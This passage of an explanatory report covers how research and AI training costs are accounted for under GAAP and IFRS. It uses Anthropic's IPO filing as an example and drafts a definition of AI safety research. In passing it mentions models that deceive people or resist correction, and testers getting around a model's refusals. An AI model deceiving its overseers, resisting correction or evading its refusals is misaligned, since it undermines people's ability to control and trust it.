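Even on the current timetable, investors will benefit only gradually, because a company may start with figures for 2027 alone, and one year doesn't show a trend. Cannon told Accounting Today that he expects investors' forecasts to improve only as several years of figures accumulate.

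### Drug companies and spending by project

The main US precedent for reporting research by purpose comes from the drug industry, where it began with letters from SEC staff rather than an accounting standard. SEC rules require a company to explain its results in a section called management's discussion and analysis. Since the 2000s, staff reviewing drug companies' filings have often asked the companies to add details of each major research project to that section. They typically ask for the project's status, its cost in each period and to date, the remaining work, and when the company expects to finish. If a company doesn't track costs by project, the staff ask it to say so, explain why, and give some other indication of where the money goes.

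Regeneron, a US drug maker, lists direct research costs for its main drug programs in its annual reports. These are largely payments to outsiders, for example for clinical trials, and its share of its partners' costs. It gives separate totals for indirect costs, such as staff pay and facilities, which it doesn't divide among the programs.

A table of each drug program's outside costs is much more than most companies disclose, but it can mislead someone who wants to rank the programs, because it omits staff time. Suppose one drug has $200 million of outside trial costs and $50 million of staff costs, while another has $100 million of trial costs and $250 million of staff costs. The table would show the first drug costing twice as much as the second, although its full cost is $250 million and the second's is $350 million.

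Drug companies defend this by saying that their scientists work on several projects at once, so any division of their pay would be arbitrary. Defense contractors face the same difficulty but still work out a cost for each IRAD project, because they can't recover the money otherwise. Drug companies have less reason to do this, and no government auditor would check the result. A company's own auditor reads management's discussion for conflicts with the financial statements but doesn't audit it.

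The other common objection is that rivals would learn which projects a company favors and how much it is spending on them. This objection is weaker once a drug reaches later trials, because US law requires companies to register most of those publicly, with the number of patients and the expected completion date. It is stronger for early research, where rivals may not know that a project exists. Large companies can also argue that no single project matters much to investors because they run so many.

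ASU 2023-07 could bring some of this detail into the audited accounts. Many small drug companies have one segment and only a few drugs in development. If the chief executive of such a company regularly sees spending for each drug, the significant amounts belong in the segment note, which the auditor checks. A company can still publish only its research total if that is all its chief executive sees, but running a company with three drugs is hard without knowing what each one costs.

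## How are the costs of software and of training AI models treated?

Software is a partial exception to the 1974 rule. GAAP lets a company record some of the cost of writing its own software as an asset, which it doesn't allow for a new drug or engine. GAAP has no separate rule for AI. According to the accounting firm Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), companies have to apply existing standards, many of which predate generative AI. A developer must decide which of three sets of rules covers each cost.

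### Sold, hosted or used in research

The rules depend on what the company plans to do with the software:

- ASC 985-20 covers software that a company sells or licenses to customers.
- ASC 350-40 covers software for the company's own use, such as an inventory system, and software that customers can reach only as an online service.
- ASC 730, the research rule, covers software that is a pilot project or that the company builds for a particular research project.

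An online service falls under ASC 985-20 only if the customer gets a licence to the software. EY's *A closer look at the FASB’s amended guidance* (2025) gives two conditions for such a licence: the customer must have the right to take possession of the software without a significant penalty, and must be able to run it on its own hardware or with another provider.

Chatbot customers usually can't take possession of the model or run it independently of the developer, so a chatbot with millions of paying users can count as internal-use software. If the developer instead sells copies of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, it applies ASC 985-20. A small model trained only to test an idea in a research project falls under ASC 730.

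### When a company can start capitalizing

Under ASC 985-20, a company expenses software development costs as research and development until the software reaches technological feasibility, then capitalizes further development costs until it releases the product. It can show feasibility with a detailed program design that leaves no high-risk problem unresolved. Otherwise, it needs a working model that performs all the major planned functions and is ready for customers to test. An AI model's answers vary, so in Crowe's view a developer has to test the model across its whole intended range rather than rely on a few favorable demonstrations.

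If a company spends $10 million a month for a year and has a working model after eleven months, it expenses $110 million and capitalizes $10 million. In practice, most companies expense the vast majority of these costs, according to KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025).

The rule for internal-use software was written in 1998 for development that proceeds in stages. A company expenses the costs of the preliminary stage, when it is still comparing options. It capitalizes the direct costs of building the software from when management has committed the money and completion is probable until the software is ready for use. Programmers now tend to work in short cycles and revise earlier work, so many projects have no clear end to the preliminary stage.

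In September 2025 the FASB issued ASU 2025-06, which removes the stages. A company will start capitalizing when management has authorized and committed the funding and it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended. Completion doesn't count as probable while there is significant development uncertainty, which exists in either of two situations:

- The software has innovations or novel, unique or unproven features, and the company hasn't yet resolved the uncertainty about them through coding and testing.
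- The company hasn't identified the most important things the software needs to do, or is still substantially revising them.

The update applies to fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, so a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year must adopt it in 2028. Companies can adopt it earlier, so until then two developers may follow different versions of the rule. The FASB expects little change for most software but thinks companies may capitalize less of what they spend on online services.

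The new test still relies on judgment. The FASB didn't specify whether a feature has to be novel to the company or to everyone. KPMG thinks a company may be able to treat a feature as novel even if a rival has already built it, provided the company has no access to the rival's expertise. But KPMG doesn't think a feature is novel just because the company has never built one like it. Two laboratories could apply this reasoning to similar models and reach different answers. The FASB rejected selective capitalization in 1974 because of this comparability problem.

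Between 2022 and 2024 the FASB considered a single set of rules for sold and internal-use software, but no consensus emerged. Investors had also asked for more transparency about software costs. The FASB considered requiring an annual table of changes in capitalized software and proposed a separate line for this spending in the cash flow statement, but the final update includes neither the table nor the separate line.

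### One model, from experiments to monitoring

The table follows a hypothetical new model that customers can use only online. ASC 360 is the rule for equipment, and ASC 350-30 is the rule for intangible assets such as licences.

| Cost | Usual treatment | Main rule | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Expensed | ASC 730 | Very little |
| Licensed data | Expensed if it serves only one research project, otherwise capitalized and amortized | ASC 730 or 350-30 | Whether the company will really use it elsewhere |
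| Rented compute | Expensed, with some exceptions | ASC 730 or 350-40 | What makes it a direct cost of one model |
| Owned chips | Capitalized and depreciated | ASC 360 | How long they will last |
| Final training run | Expensed while success is uncertain, possibly throughout | ASC 730 or 350-40 | When success becomes probable |
| Fine-tuning | Trials expensed, production runs sometimes capitalized | ASC 730 or 350-40 | When the trials end |
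| Safety testing before release | Treated like other testing, so often expensed | ASC 730 or 350-40 | Whether it is research or a final check |
| Monitoring after release | Expensed | ASC 350-40 | Which line of the income statement it belongs in |

A company clearly can't capitalize the cost of failed experiments. According to Crowe, it can't go back and capitalize the cost of successful ones either, even if they led to a finished model.

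Licensed data is harder to account for because the treatment depends on the company's intention when it buys the data. Suppose a developer pays $90 million up front to use a news archive for three years. If the archive is useful only for one research project, the developer expenses the full $90 million immediately. If the developer will also use it to train later models, it records an asset and expenses $30 million a year. Crowe therefore advises companies to document their intention at the time of purchase.

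Under ASC 350-40, data also has another use if the developer is already training a second online model with it. This is less strict than the research rule, under which a drug compound licensed for three current projects has no alternative future use. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) classes the yearly charge for shared data as an indirect cost, so the developer can't add it to the cost of a model it has capitalized. The wages of people who clean and label data for a research program are research expense.

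None of these treatments comes from a rule written specifically for data. A FASB task force once discussed the cost of database content without reaching a consensus, and the Board decided that training data was beyond the scope of ASU 2025-06.

### Is rented compute a direct cost?

Under ASC 350-40, a company can capitalize only the direct costs of a software project, such as outside services and employees' pay for the time they spend on it. The large accounting firms differ on when rented compute counts as a direct cost. KPMG generally treats cloud computing fees as indirect unless the capacity is dedicated to that software. Crowe would let a company capitalize the cost of processors it rents for a production run if usage logs connect the cost to that run.

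Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* discusses AI tools that help programmers, but its reasoning could extend to training AI models. The reasoning depends on whether the company's payment varies with how much it uses. If the company pays by the unit, usage records can measure a direct cost. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens (the pieces of text or other data that a model processes) but expects to use only 600 million. This payment is more like overhead because it would be the same whichever project used the tokens.

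The three approaches would probably treat the cost of a cluster rented by the hour for a single model the same way. They are more likely to differ when a developer has committed to years of shared capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Under KPMG's approach, a company would probably expense most of the cost of such shared compute even after a particular model was likely to succeed.

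Under ASC 985-20, a company can capitalize more of its costs, because indirect costs, including a share of its hardware costs, also qualify once the software is feasible. A developer that sells copies of its model could therefore capitalize some cluster time that it would have to expense if it offered the same model only online.

### The final run and what comes after

The final training run may use the same chips and engineers as the experiments before it. Crowe distinguishes research, which finds out whether an approach will work, from carrying out an established plan for a system the company already knows will work. Developers often train smaller versions first to forecast how the full model will perform. If those forecasts are reliable, a company could argue that success was probable before the final run began.

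But a developer usually trains a larger model partly because it hopes for abilities that smaller ones lack. Those abilities are unproven until the developer has evaluated the trained model, and by then it has paid for the run. Expensing is therefore probably the safer choice for a frontier model under the new test. A company that trains a modest model by familiar methods has a better case for capitalizing the cost of the run.

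Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. In Crowe's example, a business that fine-tunes someone else's open model expenses the work of comparing models, data sets and settings. Once it has chosen all three and management has committed to the project, it can usually capitalize the production runs. If it later changes its basic approach, it may have to start the analysis again. A developer fine-tuning its own new model is less likely to have settled on a method in advance, so it will probably expense more.

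A company treats retraining after release as new development if it adds functions, and otherwise expenses it as maintenance. An update to sold software counts as an enhancement if it significantly improves the product's marketability, while an update to online software has to let the product perform additional tasks. A retrained model that answers the same questions much more accurately might qualify under the first rule but not the second. It is also hard to say what counts as an additional task for a chatbot that people already use for almost anything.

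GAAP has no separate treatment for safety testing, so a company has to apply the general rules on testing. Checking that a nearly finished model refuses the requests it was designed to refuse resembles the acceptance testing that Crowe considers capitalizable. Probing a new model to find out what dangers it might pose is closer to exploratory benchmarking, which Crowe classes as research, though one team could do both kinds of testing in the same week.

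Safety tests could also affect when a company starts to capitalize other costs. Suppose a key requirement is that the model not help anyone build a weapon. If testers keep finding ways around its refusals and the company keeps retraining it, the company arguably hasn't resolved the development uncertainty. It should then continue to expense the training as well as the tests.

A company expenses the cost of monitoring a released model for faults and misuse, but not necessarily as research. Topic 730 excludes trouble-shooting during commercial production, so a company might include routine monitoring in the cost of serving customers. For internal-use software, GAAP doesn't specify where these expenses belong on the income statement. Many companies that sell online software put their development expenses under research, according to KPMG.

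### The same training run on rented and owned chips

A developer that rents compute for research records an expense as it receives the service. One that buys general-purpose chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Suppose a developer needs a lot of computing for one large training run and less for the research that follows. It can rent the capacity for 900 million dollars over five years or buy the chips for 900 million at the start. The example ignores power, interest, tax and resale value. The table shows its research expense in millions of dollars.

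| Year | Rented | Bought, five-year life | Bought, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 180 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 | 300 |
| 3 | 100 | 180 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 0 |
| **Total** | **900** | **900** | **900** |

If the developer rents the chips, its research expense in year 1 is more than twice what it would be if it bought them and assumed a five-year life, even though the research is the same. Buying takes more cash that year, because the developer pays the full 900 million dollars up front. From year 3, a renter reports less research expense than a buyer that assumed a five-year life.

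Management estimates the useful life of the chips, based partly on how soon newer chips will make them uneconomic to run. Choosing five years instead of three lowers the first year's expense by 120 million dollars, although the chips, the research and the cash spent are the same. If the developer assumes five years but retires the chips after three, it will have charged 540 million dollars and must write off the remaining 360 million. If it instead shortens the estimate to three years at the end of year 2, it charges the remaining 540 million dollars in year 3, and its research expense triples even if it does less research.

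A developer can also use the same chips to answer customers' questions. If the chips are used this way half the time from year 2, half of the 180 million dollars of depreciation belongs in the cost of revenue, and research expense drops to 90 million. The drop reflects only a change in how the developer uses equipment it already owns, but a reader might mistake it for a cut in the research budget. The cost of rented capacity can move between the two lines in the same way.

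Leases can narrow the difference between renting and buying. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. The cost of such a lease generally continues for the whole term, so it resembles the five-year column more than the rented one.

### Should a trained model be an asset?

The case for capitalizing training is that a company trains a model once and then earns revenue from it for some time, much as it would from a machine. In the next example, each model costs three times as much to train as the last. A year later, it earns twice its training cost, after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and is then replaced. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

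| Year | Cost of training the next model | Earned by the current model | Profit if expensed | Profit if capitalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 18 | −9 | 9 |

Every model in the table earns twice its cost, yet the company reports a loss each year under expensing because it charges the cost of the next, larger model against the current model's income. Capitalization matches each model's cost to the revenue it brings in. It would also help investors distinguish this company from one whose models never recover their cost, since both would report losses under expensing.

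However, the example assumes that every model succeeds. Suppose a rival releases a better model at the start of year 4, and the model that cost 9 billion dollars to train earns only 4 billion instead of 18 billion. If the company had capitalized the training cost, it would have reported a 3 billion dollar profit and a 9 billion dollar asset for year 3, then had to write off more than half of that asset. Such sudden losses were one reason the FASB decided in 1974 to require companies to expense R&D.

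The short life of models also weakens the case for capitalizing them. If a model lasts only a year, capitalizing it makes a large difference only when training budgets are changing quickly, which is when it is hardest to know whether the next model will earn back its cost. An outsider would also have little evidence to challenge a company that assumed a life of two years instead of one.

The cost of a single model is also hard to determine. A new model may reuse data, code and lessons from earlier ones, and some of the experiments behind it will have failed. A company that capitalizes only the final training run leaves out much of the cost of building the model, but including the experiments would mean capitalizing the kind of work that both Topic 730 and IAS 38 class as research.

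The argument for capitalizing training costs is strongest for a developer whose models reliably earn back their cost, but the accounts are prepared before anyone knows whether the latest model will do so. A developer could give investors most of the same information by expensing training costs and disclosing roughly what each model cost and earned. It would still have to explain how it divided the cost of shared compute among the models.

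## What do AI developers' research figures show?

The division of shared compute is also the main difficulty in reading a real developer's accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint.

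### Filed figures and estimates

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $16.98 billion.

Tom's Hardware describes three main functional lines. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends on running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute. Sales and marketing includes the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, and came to $3.2 billion with other partnership costs, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic also gives a total for compute and infrastructure, a natural expense, so parts of it appear in all three functional lines.

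| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | Filed |
| Total operating costs | 16.98 | Revenue plus operating loss |
| Cost of revenue | 2.38 | Filed |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.2 | Filed |
| Research, administration and anything else | 11.4 | Remainder of operating costs |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 8.95 | Filed |
| Compute for free access to Claude | At most 0.64 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
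| Compute for training, research and internal use | At least 5.93 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

The $5.93 billion is the compute total minus cost of revenue and free access. It is a minimum because the estimate for free access is a ceiling and because cost of revenue may include things other than compute, such as customer support, in which case the subtraction removes too much. The equivalent free-access estimate for the first half of 2025 was $119 million, almost all of the $120 million that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in that period.

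Tom's Hardware reports that research expense rose about fivefold in a year but doesn't give the dollar amount. Research expense was at most $11.4 billion, the amount left after the other two lines, and at least $5.9 billion if the compute estimate is right. The difference between those figures has to cover researchers' pay, data and the company's administration.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out share-based pay and some other charges. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives it as $1.62 billion for the half-year, about $2.3 billion better than the unadjusted result. Some of that difference is presumably pay for researchers, so anyone comparing developers' research costs should check whether the figures include share awards.

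About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from convertible notes and similar instruments, not from research and development. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and they became a larger liability as Anthropic's valuation rose.

### How to divide one pool of compute

Anthropic doesn't disclose its method for splitting shared compute between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Its managers must therefore have some record of where the compute goes, but they still have to choose how to divide the cost.

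Suppose a developer pays $100 million a month for a cluster with 100 units of capacity. Customers need 60 units during the twelve busy hours of the day and 20 units during the other twelve. Researchers use whatever is left. On average, customers use 40 units and researchers use 60, so if the developer divides the cost by average use, it charges $60 million to research. But the developer has to reserve 60 units for customers to cover the busy hours. If it divides the cost by reserved capacity instead, it charges $60 million to serving customers and $40 million to research.

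Both methods are reasonable. The first is based on what the chips do, and the second on the fact that the developer would need 60 units even if it did no research. Research expense is 50 percent higher under the first method, although the experiments are the same.

Anthropic's research figure may also include its internal use of Claude, since Tom's Hardware describes research and development as including any internal use. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of that code may test a new training method, but some is probably for work such as billing systems and routine repairs. If Anthropic classifies all internal use as research and development, its figure includes some work that Topic 730 would not count.

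### What a different division would do to the margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. Anthropic's was about 85 percent in the first half of 2026. The next table shows, in billions of dollars, what the figures would have been if Anthropic had assigned more of the same compute costs to serving customers.

| Compute moved from research to cost of revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Compute left for training, research and internal use | Operating loss |
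|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 85% | 5.93 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 79% | 4.93 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5.38 | 67% | 2.93 | 0.69 |

Each billion dollars moved from research expense to cost of revenue lowers the gross margin by about six percentage points but doesn't change the operating loss.

PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time required a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, and that a margin below 35 percent would reduce the company's fair value by at least 70 percent. It put the second-quarter margin at about 44 percent.

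Dividing compute differently between research and serving customers can't fully explain the gap between PitchBook's estimate and the 85 percent for the half-year. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter was about $5.6 billion, on revenue of $11.6 billion. Even if it had charged all of that to serving customers, its gross margin would have been about 52 percent. PitchBook probably overestimated the compute bill or counted other costs, such as partners' fees.

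Anthropic made a second classification choice when it treated fees to partners as a selling cost. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, and fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion. If Anthropic had put the fees in cost of revenue, its gross margin would have been below 70 percent, but its research figure would not have changed.

A company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer the higher margin, because investors tend to see the cost of serving customers as permanent and research as an investment that the company could reduce later. That distinction is weaker for an AI developer whose models soon become outdated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. If that is right, Anthropic can't cut much research without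 losing the customers who produce the margin.

This gives Anthropic a motive to shift costs, but it isn't evidence that it has done so. Its cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15 cents a year later. Cheaper serving could explain much of the fall, and Tom's Hardware suggests that a shortage of compute also limited what Anthropic could spend on customers. A company would normally have to disclose a significant change in how it classifies costs, so most of the fall is probably real. But outsiders can't check how much of it depends on how Anthropic divides its costs.

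An auditor can examine the method, but investors may have to wait for the auditor's comments. For most large listed companies, the auditor's report lists critical audit matters, the ones that required the most difficult judgments. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, these first appear in the first annual report after a company lists, not in the registration statement. capefearadvisors expects the hardest judgments at a frontier developer to concern financial instruments, revenue and leases, so the auditor might not mention the division of compute.

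### More spending or dearer compute?

Anthropic's third quarter shows another reason why research expense is a poor measure of how much research a developer does. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

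*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. That figure equals revenue plus the operating loss, so it includes the cost of serving customers as well as research and overhead.

CNN Chile reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined. The nine-month statements are unaudited. Because a large part of the increase came from compute bought at a higher price, the amount of computing Anthropic did must have grown more slowly than its costs.

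Research expense also depends on how the developer allocates the higher price. Suppose a developer has 80 units of compute at $1 million each under a long contract, with 40 used to serve customers and 40 for research. Customers then need 60 units, so the developer buys 20 more at $2 million each, bringing its total cost to $120 million for 100 units. If it allocates that cost at the average price of $1.2 million per unit, research expense rises from $40 million to $48 million, though the researchers use no more compute than before. If it assigns the cost of the extra units to serving customers, research expense stays at $40 million.

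The donation charges could also have raised Anthropic's research expense without any additional research, if the company assigned some of them to the departments where the donors work.

Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of all its compute. Because it uses the total cost, the ratio doesn't depend on how Anthropic allocates that cost. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, according to Tully. The figures for the third quarter imply about 1.72.

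The ratio of revenue to compute cost doesn't depend on how Anthropic divides its compute, but research spending lowers it just as waste would. In the first half of the year, the ratio was 1.82. If Anthropic had spent $3 billion less on compute for research, with the same sales, it would have been 2.74. A manager with a compute efficiency target would therefore have the same reason to cut research as one with a profit target.

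Research expense could also rise because Anthropic has bought too much capacity. The company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic records the expense as the capacity becomes available, and many of the contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses that capacity.

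If customers buy less than Anthropic expects, its researchers will probably use some of the spare chips. Allocating the chips' cost by use would then shift more of it to research and keep the gross margin high. A reader might think the company had decided to invest more in research, when it had overestimated its sales.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and the Chinese developers

OpenAI had not published a registration statement by the time Anthropic did. The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited results for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

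OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $3.05 per dollar in the first nine months of 2025 and $1.04 in the same months of 2026. These ratios are fairly safe to compare because they use total operating costs, so they aren't affected by how each company divides its costs between research and serving customers. But they don't show which company spent a larger share of its money on research.

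Payments to suppliers don't separate research spending from cost of revenue either. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its total costs. If all the money paid to Microsoft had come from cost of revenue, that cost would have been around $20 billion, far more than OpenAI's revenue. Some of the money therefore probably came from other budgets, such as research, but the total paid to Microsoft doesn't show how much.

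The cost of serving free users makes such comparisons harder still. In its estimate for Anthropic, Tom's Hardware apparently counts the compute for free users as a selling cost. A developer that includes it in cost of revenue will report a lower gross margin. A developer that treats free conversations mainly as data for improving its models might argue that some of the cost is research.

SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, also sells compute to Anthropic. Its prospectus lists a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers, and Tom's Hardware puts the amount at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity that Anthropic has since ordered. When Anthropic trains a model on these chips, its rent is a research expense, while SpaceX's depreciation on the same chips is a cost of serving a customer. Adding the two companies'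 compute costs to estimate industry spending would therefore count part of the cost twice.

If SpaceX rented Anthropic a cluster it had been using to train Grok, SpaceX's research expense would fall, even if the industry did as much research as before.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, report under IFRS. They must capitalize development costs that meet the conditions in IAS 38, so a lower research expense than an American rival's wouldn't necessarily mean they did less research.

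Under IFRS, a company that groups its costs by function must also disclose its total depreciation and employee pay in the notes. But neither figure includes compute that a developer rents as a service, which may be its largest research cost.

### Is there an amount for safety research?

Press reports have quoted totals from Anthropic's registration statement for compute, cost of revenue, partners' fees and similar items, but none for safety research. The statement is more than 300 pages long and may still include such an amount. The figures reported for OpenAI don't include an amount for safety research. Neither GAAP nor IFRS requires companies to disclose one, so any amount from Zhipu or MiniMax, which report under IFRS, would be voluntary.

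The cover of Anthropic's filing says that the company's public benefit purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and that it must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz argues that the rest of the document plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Disclosing how much Anthropic spends on safety research would help investors judge whether he is right about the sacrifices. The reported totals don't help, because they would be the same whether the company had spent $100 million or $2 billion on safety research in the first half of 2026.

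The reported figures also wouldn't reveal a change of priorities. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If it responded by moving a billion dollars of compute from training new models to research on controlling them, its research expense, gross margin and compute efficiency for that quarter would all stay the same.

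## Could AI safety research be defined as an accounting category?

To report that billion dollars in its accounts, a developer would need a rule for deciding which of its costs are safety research, and neither GAAP nor IFRS provides one.

People already quote safety shares as if an accounting rule defined safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require developers to devote a minimum share of all their compute, for example 25 percent, to safety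 research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development.

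These percentages are shares of different totals. If OpenAI's compute has grown tenfold since the pledge, 20 percent of the 2023 amount is 2 percent of its current compute. If research took two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as it seems to have done in the first half of the year, the 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the company's total. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but the 12 percent was apparently Anthropic's figure for a different category, research driven by AI.

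### A draft modeled on Statement No. 2

The following draft borrows the form of the 1974 rule. It is only an illustration, and no accounting board has endorsed it.

AI safety research is research or development, as Topic 730 defines them, whose main purpose is to discover how AI systems could cause serious harm, measure that danger, or create and test ways to reduce it. Serious harm means death, injury or economic damage on a large scale, or the loss of human control over AI systems. The company must write down a project's purpose before the project starts.

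Activities that typically count include:

- experiments on why models deceive people or resist correction
- the search for ways to detect such behavior, including from inside the model
- tests of new models for dangerous abilities
- the design and testing of new safeguards, and attempts to break them
- the development of tools and data for this work

Activities that typically do not count include:

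- training that mainly makes a model more useful, accurate or pleasant to deal with
- the routine operation of safeguards
- ordinary protection of offices, networks and data centers
- legal compliance, lobbying and public relations
- general research that might help safety researchers later

The definition starts from Topic 730 so that safety research is always part of a total the company already has to calculate. Accountants can't decide on technical grounds what counts as "serious harm", and a board that cared about biased hiring decisions would define it differently. IFP, a US policy institute, would direct resources towards making automated AI research safer, and its scope includes work that makes society more resilient as well as work on the models themselves.

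The costs are the same five kinds as in Statement No. 2, with rented compute treated as a contract service. A grant to an outside laboratory counts only if the laboratory does the work on the developer's behalf. (AI Futures Project would let developers meet its minimum partly by donating compute to safety nonprofits.)

The "reasonable allocation" of indirect costs that Statement No. 2 asks for is too loose for a category in which the main cost may be a cluster that everyone in the company uses, so the draft has four rules for shared work:

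1. Divide shared compute by logged use, at its average cost for the period.
2. Divide pay by recorded working time.
3. If safety work is part of a larger project, count only the extra cost it adds.
4. Count failed and abandoned safety research in full.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model and another $4 million filtering instructions for making pathogens out of the training data. If the filter is new enough to count as development, the developer reports $4 million of safety research, not $504 million.

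The rule on abandoned work follows *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). The paper addresses laws that apply to a model once its development passes a cost or compute threshold, which give developers a reason to report low figures. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model whose output DeepSeek used to train V3. The paper would count all of a project's technical costs, including versions the developer discarded, but not free resources that others had already published. It would accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available. It leaves out human labor, which a financial category has to include.

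A developer could make a large financial sacrifice for safety without increasing its reported safety research. If it scraps a model that cost $300 million to train for failing safety tests, none of that money counts as safety research under the draft, because the developer spent it to get a product. Revenue lost by delaying a release doesn't count either, because accounts don't record sales that never happened.

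### Hard cases

Training from human feedback probably involves the most money. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The same process can teach a model to explain a tax form clearly and to refuse to help with a poison. Under the draft, most of this is ordinary product development, and only the extra cost of developing the refusals counts as safety research. If 80,000 out of 1 million comparisons concern dangerous requests, the developer can count 8 percent of what it paid for comparisons. The training compute is harder to divide, because a single run may use all the comparisons.

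Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Their work counts as safety research if they are looking for signs of deception, but not if they want to know why the model is slow at arithmetic. Much of the field is basic science with no single intended use. For basic research, Statement No. 2 requires only a hope that the knowledge will be useful. A hope of improving safety would be very easy to claim, so the draft requires a written purpose. Even so, two honest companies could write different purposes for the same experiment.

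Testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon clearly counts as safety research. Running the same standard test on every small update is closer to quality control. A developer that builds simulated computer networks to measure a model's hacking ability can also use them later to train a model to hack better, and the cost of that training isn't a safety research expense.

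Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so securing the weights protects the public. But the weights are also among the developer's most valuable property, and the developer would guard them even if the model were harmless. The draft therefore excludes routine security and includes only research into protection beyond what the business needs. This is one of the weaker parts of the draft, because nobody can observe how much security a company would have bought for commercial reasons alone.

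Content moderation, the work of reviewing and blocking individual conversations, is easier to classify because it is routine. When a developer monitors a released model, designing a new monitor counts as development but running it doesn't, although running it may cost far more. AI Futures Project notes that some safety methods need large amounts of compute while the model is in use. A developer that finishes a monitor and applies it to every conversation would report less safety research than the year before, though its models may be safer. It would make sense to report the cost of running safeguards on a separate line.

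Automated safety researchers are AI agents that carry out safety experiments. The compute they use counts as safety research expense, much as a human researcher's pay does, but a developer should report its own compute at cost rather than at the price it charges customers. If its gross margin is 85 percent, it should report about $1.5 million for usage that would sell for $10 million. The cost of training the underlying model doesn't count, because otherwise a company could argue that every better model will eventually help safety researchers, and relabel all its research as safety research.

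### Purpose or team?

The draft classifies work by its purpose. A company could instead count everything its safety teams spend, or everything that measurably makes models safer.

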